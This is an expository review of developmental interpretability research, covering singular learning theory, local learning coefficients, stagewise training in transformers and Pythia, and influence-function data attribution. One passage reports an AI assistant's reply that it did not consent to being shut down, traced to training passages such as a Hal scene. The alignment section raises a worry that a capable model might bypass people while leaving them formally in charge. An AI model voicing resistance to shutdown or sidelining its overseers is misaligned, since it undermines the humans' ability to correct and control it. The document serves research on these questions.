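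The constant $\beta$ controls the noise. Where the loss surface is flat, the noise hardly raises the loss, so the estimate is low. In a bowl, each weight adds an average of $1/(2n\beta)$ to the loss, which gives the correct estimate of $d/2$. The result depends on the researcher's choice of $\beta$ and the strength of the pull. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) criticises the pull as ad hoc and the sampling as slow, and proposes a related measure of volume that needs only a few samples.

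### A model that changes its solution

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, looked for the same trade-off in real training. Their two-layer transformer, with 2.65 million parameters, read sequences of 16 examples. Each example paired a list of eight numbers, $x$, with an output $y = t^\top x$ plus noise, where the hidden vector $t$ stayed the same throughout the sequence. The model had to predict each output from the examples before it. The hidden vectors used in training came from a fixed collection of $M$ vectors. They varied $M$ from 1 to 32,768 and also trained a model on an unlimited supply of hidden vectors.

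There are two good ways to estimate $t$. A general method called ridge regression works for any hidden vector. A memorising method compares the examples with each of the $M$ vectors from training and averages those vectors, giving the most weight to the ones that fit best:

$$\hat{t}_{\text{ridge}} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^\top Y \qquad \hat{t}_{\text{mem}} = \frac{\sum_m k_m t_m}{\sum_m k_m}, \quad k_m = e^{-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j - t_m^\top x_j)^2}$$

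Here $X$ and $Y$ contain the inputs and outputs so far, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. Memorising gives the lowest possible loss on the training data for any finite $M$, but it fails on new hidden vectors.

With up to 128 vectors, the fully trained models behaved like the memorising method, and with 362 or more they behaved like ridge regression. With between 16 and 128 vectors, the models first moved towards ridge regression and then away from it, and their error on new hidden vectors fell and then rose. Someone who tested only the finished model would see that it memorised, but not that it had earlier been close to a general solution.

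Carroll and colleagues explain this with the free energy formula. With very few vectors, memorising them is both simpler and more accurate than ridge regression, so the model learns to memorise directly. With more vectors, memorising is still more accurate but also more complex, so the model approaches ridge regression first. With a great many, memorising improves accuracy so little that the model never switches to it. LLC estimates were mostly consistent with this account. The estimate for memorising models rose with $M$, and overtook that of ridge regression at about the value of $M$ where models began to approach ridge regression first. However, it stopped rising above $M = 32$, which Carroll and colleagues did not expect. They suspect that the memorising models with larger $M$ had only partly learned to memorise.

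The account also has gaps. According to the formula, the more accurate solution must eventually replace the other, however large $M$ is, but the models with 362 or more vectors still used ridge regression at the end of training. Carroll and colleagues considered limited capacity and too little training as possible reasons, but reached no firm conclusion. In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and much later learns a general rule, so complexity falls instead of rising. The two main terms of the formula cannot explain this fall when both solutions fit the data equally well.

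### Is training anything like Bayesian inference?

Language models are trained by gradient descent, which follows a single path through the weights, rather than by Bayesian inference, which produces a distribution over all possible weights. Carroll and colleagues treat the number of training steps as if it were the number of examples $n$, and say that this is an analogy. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that gradient descent does not necessarily find the weights that the posterior favours, and *Patterning* calls the correspondence between the two a hypothesis rather than a theorem.

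The parentheses models suggest that the gap is real. For independent examples, the posterior depends on which examples the model has seen but not on their order, yet changing the order alone could almost reverse what a model did on the test strings. Treating each training run as a random draw from the posterior, with the order supplying the randomness, could explain this only if the two rules had almost identical LLCs. Both rules fit the training data perfectly, so the formula's main terms give odds of $n^{\Delta\lambda}$, where $\Delta\lambda$ is the difference in LLC. With $n = 200{,}000$ examples, a difference of just 1 means odds of 200,000 to 1, so nearly every run should end up with the same rule.

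The theory can still be useful for predicting the direction of an effect. According to *Patterning*, changing the data to alter the balance between the two LLCs shifted the share of models that learned each rule. But it is risky to use the formula to predict exact odds or when a particular model will switch.

### Disputes about the theory

Some critics accept the Bayesian picture but object to other parts of the theory. In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Skalse (2023) considers gradient descent similar enough to Bayesian sampling. He argues instead that the theory does not explain why neural networks generalise, or do well on new examples after training on relatively few. A low LLC means that many nearby weight settings work, but Skalse points out that the function need not be simple in any ordinary sense.

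Skalse's counterexample is a model that fits polynomials up to the fourth degree with 15 parameters, far more than the five coefficients require. The coefficient of $x^4$, for instance, is a product of five parameters. Skalse argues that the LLC in this model favours a complicated polynomial over a simpler one that fits the data just as well. In his view, the real explanation is that far more weight settings of a neural network compute simple functions than complicated ones, and he says that assuming this makes singular learning theory unnecessary. He adds that the theory's theorems concern unlimited data, where older theories already explain why learning succeeds.

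Daniel Murfet, who co-wrote *Patterning*, replied below the post that he wasn't sure the LLC ranked the polynomials as Skalse claimed, but he agreed that one could construct such a case. He thought the theory had nearly explained how a model with far more parameters than it needs can generalise at all, but conceded that it was far from explaining why neural networks in particular do so on natural data. He saw its value in explaining sudden transitions and the formation of structures, and Skalse agreed that it might help there.

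Patrick Forré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, disputed Skalse's claim that the theory ignores how weights map to functions. The learning coefficient $\lambda$ depends on that map, as well as on the prior and the data. A Bayesian learner's expected error on new data is about $\lambda/n$ when the number of training examples, $n$, is large. Forré is correct, but he doesn't fully answer Skalse, because he doesn't explain why $\lambda$ would be low for the functions that people want networks to learn.

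This dispute matters less for tracing structures to data, where the question is usually how training a given network leads to one of two particular solutions. Researchers can estimate the LLC of each solution without assuming that it matches intuitions about simplicity, but they need trained models of both kinds to do so. They can't use the formula or the estimator to predict, before training a model on a given dataset, which solutions are possible or what their LLCs will be.

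A more technical criticism is that the estimates may not measure the quantity the theorems describe. Dmitry Vaintrob argues in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* that the theorems may apply only with far more data than anyone will ever have, possibly an amount exponential in the number of parameters. They also depend on exact redundancy, which small imperfections destroy. For example, suppose the earlier loss were $a^2 + 0.0001b^2$ instead of $a^2$, with $b$ between −1 and 1. When the permitted loss is well above 0.0001, $b$ hardly matters and the volume shrinks as if $\lambda$ were 1/2. Far below that level, $b$ matters too, and $\lambda$ is 1. The theorem is about the value 1, but an estimate made with a realistic amount of data would be close to 1/2.

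Vaintrob gives two examples in which he thinks the theory's predictions fail even for Bayesian learning. In networks that learn addition on a clock face, the free energy depends on how the weights are spread across the whole population of neurons, not on the surroundings of any one solution. The second example approximates a typical weight matrix from a trained network by a product of smaller matrices. Here the theory requires a clear gap in size between the important and negligible parts of the matrix, but in practice the sizes fall off gradually. Vaintrob still likes much of the experimental work, including studies that use LLC estimates. He would call these results thermodynamic, because the quantities have close counterparts in physics and are informative whether or not the limit applies. On this view, an LLC estimate is a useful measurement of the slack around a solution at a certain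 scale, which is enough for most of the experiments.

### Does safety depend on this knowledge?

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that it does. Their argument for why alignment, which they define as making an AI system try to do what a human wants, needs an understanding of how data shape structure goes roughly as follows:

1. Developers align models mainly by shaping the data, for example with selected answers, human ratings or written principles.
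2. The data shape the structures inside a model, and these structures determine how it behaves on inputs unlike those in training.
3. Models that perform equally well in training and on standard tests can contain different structures, so good results don't guarantee good behaviour elsewhere.
4. Even if the intended behaviour fits the data best, training may settle on a simpler alternative that fits slightly less well.
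5. Powerful AI systems will encounter conditions that their training did not cover, and mistakes there could be dangerous.

They conclude that developers who want to align such systems through data need to know which structures the data will produce and what those structures will do in new situations.

The parentheses models are good evidence that models can perform equally well while following different rules. There is weaker evidence that training favours simpler alternatives to the intended solution. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues reason that human values involve many exceptions and fine distinctions, so a shortcut that works in most training cases could be much simpler than the values themselves. They also worry that a very capable model might learn a pattern that is real, such as human decisions being comparatively poor, and bypass people while leaving them formally in charge. Their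 main experimental support is the study by Carroll and colleagues, which shows that training can approach a simpler solution before a more accurate one. In that study, however, the simpler solution was the one that worked on new problems, so a preference for simplicity can help alignment as well as harm it.

The formula gives some idea of when such a shortcut could persist. Suppose a model trains on a trillion tokens. A shortcut that raises the average loss by 0.01 would need an LLC lower by about 360 million to keep its advantage. But if the shortcut raises the loss by one unit on only one token in a billion, an LLC lower by 37 is enough. If the formula is even roughly right for large models, the danger lies in flaws that the training data rarely expose, which ordinary tests are also likely to miss.

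Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues consider the objection that no theory is needed, since developers built today's models, and made them fairly well-behaved, mostly by trial and error. They respond that tinkering was also enough for steam engines until engineers pushed them to higher pressures and temperatures. Fatal accidents and government investigations followed, and a proper theory of heat became necessary for safety. Hoogland (2025) makes the same comparison in the talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*. The comparison makes it plausible that theory will eventually be needed, but it doesn't show that current methods are close to their limit. Defenders of trial and error could also point out that Li and colleagues told the two rules apart with a simple test. However, that test was easy to write only because they already knew both rules, and developers of a large model generally don't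 know the possible rules in advance.

In the same study, Li and colleagues looked at what attention heads did at the end of ordinary strings. In some models, a head consistently distinguished positions where closing parentheses outnumbered opening ones from all other positions. Among the two-layer and three-layer models with such a head, 96% went on to reject most of the test strings. About a third of the models that rejected most of them had no such head, so its absence was less informative. Li and colleagues could predict behaviour on unfamiliar inputs from a model's internals, without testing the model on those inputs or knowing how the data had produced the internals.

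They then made every head attend equally to all earlier symbols, which removed these patterns. In models with the most common type of head, this strengthened the nesting rule. The head reliably indicated the rule but interfered with carrying it out. This complicates the idea that structures determine behaviour, since a structure that looks responsible for a rule may not be the one that implements it.

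Another objection is that we may be unable to understand models well enough to make them safe, in which case it would be better to work on safeguards around deployed models and on policy. In response, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues point to sparse autoencoders, which have found many understandable features in large language models, and to the physicist Arthur Eddington, who wrote in 1926 about studying the interior of stars, which no telescope could reach. But they also consider it quite plausible that the objection is right. If so, their argument is a reason to be careful about deploying powerful models at all, rather than a plan for making them safe.

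## What does the order in which structures form reveal?

Models trained on the same data can end up following different rules, so it helps to watch a model train as well as examine it afterwards. In a typical developmental study, researchers save checkpoints, measure the same things at each one, and look for periods when the results change. For each period, they then look for a pattern in the data that the model began to use.

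Olsson and colleagues did this for induction heads in 2022. They found that the heads and in-context learning appeared abruptly and together, which they called a phase change. They could design a test for induction heads because they already knew what these heads do, but nobody has such a test for most structures. The LLC, the measure of complexity from singular learning theory, is attractive partly because researchers can estimate it without knowing what structure they are looking for.

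### Stages in a small language model

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, trained a two-layer transformer with about 3 million parameters and estimated its LLC throughout training. Wherever the curve briefly levelled off, they marked a boundary between stages. They then searched for changes inside the model that fell within each stage:

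| Training steps | What the model learns |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | Which token tends to follow which |
| 900–6,500 | Common phrases of three or four tokens, using token positions |
| 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads form |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form, and in-context learning improves |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

Other training runs went through similar stages. In each of the first four, the model learns a harder pattern in text than in the stage before, or develops part of the mechanism needed for one. The stages overlap more than the table shows. The heads that later made up the induction circuit began to use one another's output during the second stage, before their attention patterns or the model's predictions had measurably changed.

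The LLC also fell during the third stage, so by this measure the model became simpler while new heads were forming. It fell again late in the training of a second, much smaller transformer, which learned linear regression from examples in its context. There, many weights in a normalisation layer went to zero, and the model got worse at handling unusually large inputs. Hoogland and colleagues say that current theories don't fully explain these falls. They also leave it to future work to determine whether changes in the LLC cause changes in structure. A later version of the paper replaced "Drives" in the title with "and", which fits the evidence better.

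### One head and one kind of text

An LLC for the whole model can't identify which component is changing, or which text it is changing for. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, therefore restricted the measure in two ways. They varied the weights of a single head $h$ and kept all the others fixed, and they could compute the loss on a chosen kind of text $q$, such as computer code. If $V_{h,q}(\epsilon)$ is the volume of settings of that head's weights for which the loss on $q$ stays within $\epsilon$ of its current value, then the refined LLC is the exponent in

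$$V_{h,q}(\epsilon) \propto \epsilon^{\lambda(h,q)}$$

A high value means that the head's weights have to be specified precisely for the model to predict that kind of text well.

In the same kind of two-layer model, the heads' curves started out similar and then diverged. Wang and colleagues used a standard clustering algorithm to group the curves by shape, and the groups matched the types of head they had identified from behaviour. Induction heads ended with low values. The heads with the highest values were those that memorise "multigrams", which are common combinations of tokens that need not be adjacent, such as "neither" followed later by "nor".

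The model's two induction heads had almost identical values on ordinary training text, but one had a clearly higher value on code. Removing that head did the most damage to predictions of repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters, as one would expect if it were partly specialised in code. Wang and colleagues suggest that code may have shaped it. However, the measurement only shows which text the head matters for now, and the head could have become useful for code by learning from other text that looks similar. Training a model without code and checking whether the two heads still differ would be a more direct test.

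The refined LLC also led Wang and colleagues to a circuit that nobody had described before. They measured each head's refined LLC on text generated by a one-layer transformer, which can produce only simple multigrams. Partway through training, the values for the first layer's multigram heads began to fall, as if these heads were losing what they had learned about simple multigrams. Wang and colleagues guessed that the heads had begun passing information to multigram heads in the second layer, so that the two layers could handle harder cases together.

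To test the guess, Wang and colleagues took a second-layer head that helps to match brackets and disrupted only what it received from the first-layer multigram heads. Late in training, this made the model worse at closing nested brackets, such as those in "(a (b) c)", and the effect began about when they expected. By the end of training, the disruption had little effect on unnested brackets. This is good evidence for the circuit because it doesn't depend on the LLC estimates being accurate. Wang and colleagues concede that they can't guarantee the estimated values are accurate for transformers, but they say they have some reason to trust how the estimates rank the heads.

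### Circuits and features in larger models

Most work on larger models uses Pythia, a family of open language models that the research group EleutherAI released with 154 checkpoints each. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters over 300 billion tokens of training. They chose four simple tasks, such as completing "After Ana and Tom had lunch, Tom gave the bill to" with "Ana". At each checkpoint, they looked for the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance.

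Induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens of training in most of the models. The heads that copy the right name in the Ana and Tom task appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens. Beyond a certain size, larger models did not learn the tasks any sooner. Some heads later did their job more weakly or stopped, but performance held up because other heads carried out the same algorithm. This makes it harder to trace a structure to its training data, because a head found in the finished model may have replaced the one that first learned the task.

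*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) tracks features instead of circuits, in Pythia models with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. It uses a crosscoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder that takes in activations from many checkpoints at once, in this case 32 of the 154 checkpoints. The crosscoder gives each feature a separate vector at each checkpoint, and the vector's length indicates how strongly the feature is present there.

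Some features were there by chance in the random starting weights. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000. Before that, the models had mainly learned how common each token is and which tokens tend to follow which. More complex features tended to peak later, but the link was fairly weak. When a language model rated the complexity of 100 features from 1 to 5, the ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with peak time, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation.

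In the larger model, features that respond to the previous token formed around steps 1,000 to 5,000, and induction features formed mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. The order agrees with the small model, but the dates differ from those of the heads, so the date of induction depends on whether one measures features or heads. Step 10,000 is about 21 billion tokens into training, ten times as far as when Tigges and colleagues found induction heads in smaller Pythia models. The features probably form later because an induction head can copy any token, whereas features that respond to particular kinds of repeated text keep accumulating long after the head works.

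Features can also change without a visible change in behaviour. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), which compares pairs and triplets of checkpoints, describes features that shifted from representing single tokens to representing grammatical categories, even after accuracy on the task had levelled off.

In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) trained separate autoencoders at seven checkpoints of two Pythia models and matched features that respond to the same tokens. They report that features appear and disappear about 40 times faster in the first 1% of training than afterwards. Some of this difference may come from the spacing of the checkpoints. The first interval lasts 1,000 steps and the next 9,000, so the rate per step would fall ninefold even if both intervals contained the same number of new features. The method also misses any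 feature that appears and disappears between two checkpoints.

They also found about 50 features in each model that persisted through most of training. Most of these existed by step 1,000, and about a third were already weakly active at step 0. If that is right, these features came partly from the random starting weights and were then strengthened by training.

### A shared order of skills

A stronger claim is that all language models learn skills in roughly the same order. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, call this the implicit curriculum hypothesis. They tested it with 53 simple tasks, such as giving a country's capital or the plural of a noun, and 38 that combine simple ones, such as translating a word and then writing it in capitals. The models ranged from 410 million to 13 billion parameters and came from the Pythia, OLMo and LLM360 families,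 which all have public checkpoints. Liu and colleagues tested about 20 checkpoints of each model and counted a task as learned once accuracy passed a fixed threshold.

Models first learned to copy and to work out whom a simple pronoun refers to. Next they learned to change letters to upper or lower case, then to change word forms, then to do tasks that need knowledge, such as translation, and finally to reason in several steps. At a threshold of 80%, the rank correlation between two models' orders averaged 0.81 over 45 pairs, where 1 would mean identical orders. A combined task emerged no earlier than either of its parts in 54 of 76 cases, before one of them in 19, and before both in three.

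The agreement dropped substantially when Liu and colleagues replaced the fixed threshold with a relative one, counting a task as learned once a model reached a set fraction of its own best score. They argue, reasonably, that a weak model can reach a relative threshold without really being able to do the task. But with a fixed threshold, hard tasks pass 80% late or never in any model, no matter when the model starts to improve at them, so part of the shared order may simply be a ranking by difficulty.

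The Amber model trained mainly on natural language and the Crystal model on a mixture with much more code, yet their orders had a correlation of 0.87. This makes the hypothesis more convincing but the order less useful for finding origins, because quite different training data led to much the same sequence.

### The LLC at a billion parameters

In small transformers, changes in the LLC coincided with the formation of known structures. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) checked whether anything similar holds in the billion-parameter model Pythia-1B. The paper first identified a circuit of 26 components for closing brackets, using only interventions such as removing a component's output. It then measured all 144 of the model's components at all 154 checkpoints.

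At this model size, the usual sampling method for the LLC moved each weight by several times its typical magnitude and changed the model's predictions, so it was no longer sampling near the trained model. Pulling the weights toward their trained values strongly enough to prevent this produced an estimate that reflected only the pull. Ji and colleagues therefore confined their measurements to small weight changes that preserve the model's predictions.

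At the final checkpoint, components with higher LLC estimates tended to have a larger effect when removed, with a rank correlation of 0.64. To follow components through training, the study used a related quantity, the Fisher trace, which measures how strongly the predictions respond to small changes in a component's weights. Changes in a component's Fisher trace had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in the effect of removing it.

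Most of the apparent match, however, comes from a trend that all components share, because comparing each component's Fisher trace with the typical removal effect across the whole model still gives a correlation of 0.50. Another estimate, which counts the directions in which the weights are tightly constrained, was more specific to individual components but hardly followed the growth of the bracket circuit. The correlation at the final checkpoint also fell from 0.64 to 0.16 on natural text containing brackets, although Ji and colleagues had not identified the circuit on such text. Researchers therefore cannot yet rely on these measures to detect a new circuit forming in a model of this size, let alone to find the data behind it.

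### How sudden are the transitions?

Induction heads are still the best example in language models of the phase transitions that the founders of developmental interpretability expected, but even their formation looks less abrupt when examined closely. In the small model that Hoogland and colleagues studied, the stage in which induction heads form lasted 8,500 steps, as long as all the training before it. The researchers placed stage boundaries on a logarithmic time scale, which makes late stages look shorter. They also expect changes in larger models to be more gradual.

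Gaps between public checkpoints can make a gradual change look abrupt. Pythia has checkpoints at steps 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then at every thousandth step, with none between steps 512 and 1,000. This gap comes just before induction heads and most features seem to appear. A feature that grew steadily through the gap would seem to have formed all at once. Later in training, where checkpoints are closer together relative to the training elapsed, Ge and colleagues found both abrupt and gradual features.

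A sudden drop in the loss can also follow slow preparation. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) found that transformers learning tasks such as addition and multiplication were already computing the necessary intermediate results while the loss was barely moving. Many of these computations disappeared after the drop. In *In-Context Algebra* (2025), small models learned their first skills in the same order from run to run, with sharp drops in the loss, but later skills emerged more gradually. Sharp transitions are therefore not the general rule, and a method that detects only jumps will miss much of what forms gradually.

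### From timing to cause

The order in which structures form can rule out some explanations. For example, an induction head can't depend on a structure that forms only after the head works. If the same order recurs across random initialisations, it isn't due to chance in a single run, and if it recurs across model sizes, it probably doesn't depend on the model's capacity. Agreement between Pythia models is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, though, because they were all trained on the same text in the same order.

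Even when models form structures in the same order, that doesn't show whether the order comes from the data or from something else the models share. All the language models in these studies are transformers trained by gradient descent to predict the next token, on text with many regularities in common. Induction heads form after previous-token heads at least partly because the induction circuit needs both, and that dependence reflects how transformers work as much as it reflects the text.

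It is even harder to use the time a structure formed to identify the data responsible for it. Developers usually shuffle pretraining data, so repeated word pairs are present from the first batch, long before induction heads form, and the data doesn't change when the heads appear. Likewise, the deep linear network learns its regularities at different times although all of them are present in the data from the start. Looking at the text the model was trained on just before a transition doesn't help much either, because the examples with the most influence on a component are spread evenly over training, and a document's influence changes as the model develops.

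Researchers can learn more by changing the data and checking whether the stages change. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) did this in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, using a simulated mouse that earns a reward for reaching cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in some episodes and in a random place in the rest. They also extended the free energy formula to reinforcement learning by replacing the loss with regret, the gap between the reward an agent gets and the best it could get. The proof needs extra conditions, which hold, for example, when every action has a predictable result and the network can represent an optimal strategy.

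The formula suggests that an agent should move from simple strategies with high regret to complex ones with low regret. With the cheese in a random place in 60% of episodes, agents typically went through three phases:

1. They moved up or left at random, wherever the cheese was.
2. They headed for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it was on the way.
3. They went straight to the cheese.

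Over 25 runs, the LLC estimates for these phases averaged 28, 126 and 329. The jumps between phases were fairly sudden, and the LLC rose at each one as regret fell. The LLC then drifted down during the last phase while the behaviour stayed the same. This fall was similar to those in the small transformers.

When Elliott and colleagues put the cheese in a random place in 70% of episodes, some agents skipped the second phase, in which agents seek the corner. An earlier study had found that if the cheese is always in the corner during training, agents learn to seek the corner and keep going there when the cheese is elsewhere. The corner-seeking phase therefore depends on a pattern in the training episodes. The evidence comes from varying that pattern rather than from when the phase occurred. The phase also depends on how much delay reduces the value of a reward. When delay reduced it less, every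 agent skipped the phase even with the cheese in a random place in 60% of episodes, so the same mix of episodes may or may not produce the phase.

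## How is an output attributed to training documents?

Elliott and colleagues used agents small enough to retrain on a different mix of training episodes. For a large language model, attribution methods usually have to estimate the effect of removing a document rather than measure it by retraining. The best-known method is the influence function, which comes from 1970s statistics.

### The influence function

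Let $\ell(z,\theta)$ be the loss on a training example $z$, and let $L(\theta)$ be the average loss over all $N$ examples. Suppose training ends at the weights $\theta^*$ that minimise $L$. If $z$ now gets a little extra weight $\epsilon$, the best weights shift to

$$\theta^*(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta\,\left[L(\theta) + \epsilon\,\ell(z,\theta)\right]$$

The gradient is zero at a minimum, so

$$\nabla L(\theta^*(\epsilon)) + \epsilon\,\nabla \ell(z,\theta^*(\epsilon)) = 0$$

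Now differentiate with respect to $\epsilon$ and set $\epsilon = 0$. The first term becomes $H\,\frac{d\theta^*}{d\epsilon}$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives that describes how sharply $L$ curves in each direction. The second term becomes $\nabla\ell(z,\theta^*)$. Solving for the derivative gives

$$\frac{d\theta^*}{d\epsilon}\bigg|_{\epsilon=0} = -H^{-1}\nabla \ell(z,\theta^*)$$

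Every example already has a weight of $1/N$ in the average, so removing $z$ corresponds to $\epsilon = -1/N$.

For example, suppose a model has a single weight $\theta$, the data are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the loss on a number $x$ is $\frac{1}{2}(x-\theta)^2$. The best $\theta$ is the mean, 4. The second derivative is 1, so $H = 1$. The gradient of the loss on the number 10 is $4 - 10 = -6$, so the influence is $+6$. With $\epsilon = -1/4$, the formula predicts that removing 10 will change the estimate by $-1.5$. The true change is $-2$, since the mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2.

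The predicted change is too small because the formula uses the curvature of all four losses, and only three quarters of that curvature remains after 10 is removed. Dividing $-1.5$ by 0.75 gives the true change, $-2$. For a mean of $N$ numbers, the true change is $N/(N-1)$ times the predicted one, so with a thousand numbers the error is about 0.1%.

For a language model, the interesting quantity is usually an output rather than the weights. If $f(\theta)$ is the log-probability of an answer, the chain rule gives the influence of $z$ on it:

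$$I_f(z) = -\nabla f(\theta^*)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(z,\theta^*)$$

The same formula applies to any quantity that varies smoothly with the weights, including the score of a single attention head. The last factor describes how training on $z$ pushes the weights. The inverse Hessian amplifies this push in directions where the rest of the data constrains the weights only weakly, and the first factor converts the resulting movement into a change in $f$.

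*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought the formula to modern machine learning. In one example, a simple classifier separates handwritten 1s from 7s. The full formula shows that some training images of a 7 make the classifier less sure of a given test 7, because they look so unlike it. Without the Hessian, every training 7 appears to help. Koh and Liang also removed 500 influential images, one at a time, from the training data of a ten-digit classifier and retrained it after each removal. The resulting changes closely matched the formula's predictions. Unlike a neural network, though, that classifier has a single best solution.

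### Approximating the Hessian

For a model with 52 billion weights, the Hessian has about $2.7 \times 10^{21}$ entries. It may also have no inverse. In the earlier example of a loss $a^2$ that does not depend on the weight $b$, the curvature along $b$ is zero, so inverting the Hessian would mean dividing by zero. Training usually stops before it reaches a minimum, so the loss may also curve downwards in some directions.

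Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, got around the last two problems by asking a slightly different question. They replaced $H$ with an approximation $G$ that never has negative curvature, and added a constant $\lambda$, known as damping, in every direction:

$$I_f(z) \approx -\nabla f(\theta)^\top (G+\lambda I)^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(z,\theta)$$

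This estimates how the finished model would adjust to fit $z$ slightly better, with penalties for changing its predictions on other training data and for moving far from its current weights. That is a much more local question than how the model would have turned out if it had been trained without $z$. Grosse and colleagues therefore expect the method to miss the formation of complex circuits and other large reorganisations, which are what developmental interpretability studies.

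To make the inverse affordable, they used EK-FAC, short for eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature. It works in three steps:

1. Treat the weights in different layers as if they did not interact, so that each layer has its own, much smaller table.
2. Within a layer, the gradient for a weight at one token is an incoming activation multiplied by an error signal from the layer's output. Assume that these two vary independently. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs then needs two tables with 17 million entries in total, instead of one with 16 trillion.
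3. Keep the main directions that these tables pick out, but measure the curvature along each of them again from actual gradients.

Neither independence assumption is exactly true. Grosse and colleagues also held the attention weights fixed and computed influence only through the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately and contain most of a transformer's weights. Since induction heads are attention heads, this version can't measure how a document would change them.

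Even when the inverse is quick to compute, the method still requires a gradient for every candidate document. Computing these for a whole corpus would take about as much compute as pretraining, so Grosse and colleagues handled dozens of outputs in one pass and searched only a sample of at least 10 million 512-token passages. To check EK-FAC, they compared it with direct solutions of the local problem on small networks and on a language model with 810 million parameters. It was about as accurate as an older iterative method and far faster. The comparison confirms that EK-FAC solves the local problem well, but not that its answers predict what retraining would do.

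### Documents for facts and documents for reasoning

Grosse and colleagues studied four Anthropic models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. In one test, they looked for the training passages that most influenced an AI assistant's reply that it did not consent to being shut down. For the smallest model, these passages shared phrases with the reply, such as "continue existing", but were otherwise irrelevant. For the largest, they included a scene from a science fiction novel about Hal, a spaceship's computer whose crew has to leave, and a story about a man close to death in a desert. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) adds that English passages had more influence on Korean and Turkish versions of the reply as the models got larger.

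The reply came from a larger, fine-tuned model, while the analysis covered pretrained ones. The analysis can therefore suggest why the model could already produce such a reply before fine-tuning, but not why the assistant gave it.

No single passage accounted for an output. An influence of 1 would multiply the probability of the whole reply by about 2.7, and values above 0.1 were rare. Influence was still quite concentrated, with the top 1% of passages accounting for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence in the 22-billion-parameter model. Famous quotations were different, and when the output was a line from the Gettysburg Address, all the top passages contained that text.

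The method also showed that what the models learned from a sentence depended on the order of its parts. Grosse and colleagues invented a president, Zorald Pfaff, and measured how training on various sentences would affect the completion of "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was". Sentences that gave the office first and the name second had a strong influence, even when reworded. Sentences that gave the name first had much less influence, and deleting the office from them made no further difference, so the remaining influence came from the string "Zorald Pfaff" alone.

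In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used the same technique to compare answers to factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, with answers to simple mathematical questions that needed a few steps, such as finding the slope of a line through two points. They ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on the answers of two models made by Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters.

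For factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. For reasoning questions, the researchers found it twice for the smaller model and never for the larger. A lack of answers in the sample doesn't fully explain this, since for 13 of 20 arithmetic questions they found documents that contained the result of one of the steps, but these documents ranked low.

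Documents that influenced one slope question tended to influence the others too, even though the questions used different numbers. Many of these documents showed how to compute a slope. At least one that did so ranked in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger model. Documents from the question-and-answer network StackExchange were ten times as common near the top of the rankings as in the sample. Ruis and colleagues concluded that the models had learned procedures from documents instead of looking up answers.

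That reading is plausible, and it fits the distinction between documents and patterns. A fact may depend on the few documents that state it, while a procedure depends on something that many documents share. However, the sample covered only 2.5 billion tokens, and Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the models might have relied on rare documents outside it, though they think this unlikely for such simple arithmetic. They also found that the formatting of the steps explained some of the similarity between questions. As descriptions of large models, both studies are now mainly of historical interest, because current models reason far better and Grosse and colleagues found that influence patterns change with model size.

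In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. They attributed this to errors in the approximate inverse, to fine-tuning that may not have reached a minimum and, more fundamentally, to the fact that a change in a model's weights need not correspond to a change in its behaviour.

### Following the training run

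Trajectory methods don't assume that training reached a minimum. They use a record of the run to estimate what would have happened if one example had been missing from one step. Leaving $z$ out of step $s$ changes the weights by $\eta_s\nabla\ell(z,\theta_s)$, because that is what the step would have subtracted. Each later step then alters this difference. To a first approximation, the final loss on a test example $z'$ changes by

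$$\Delta \approx \eta_s\,\nabla\ell(z',\theta_T)^\top\left[\prod_{t=s+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta_tH_t)\right]\nabla\ell(z,\theta_s)$$

where $T$ is the number of steps and $H_t$ is the Hessian at step $t$.

The product in the middle describes how training forgets. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 1, each later step removes 10% of the difference. About 35% is left after 10 steps and 0.5% after 50. In a direction with no curvature, the difference never fades. If $z$ takes part in every step and the curvature $h$ stays constant, the remainders add up to

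$$\eta\left(1 + (1-\eta h) + (1-\eta h)^2 + \dots\right) = \frac{1}{h}$$

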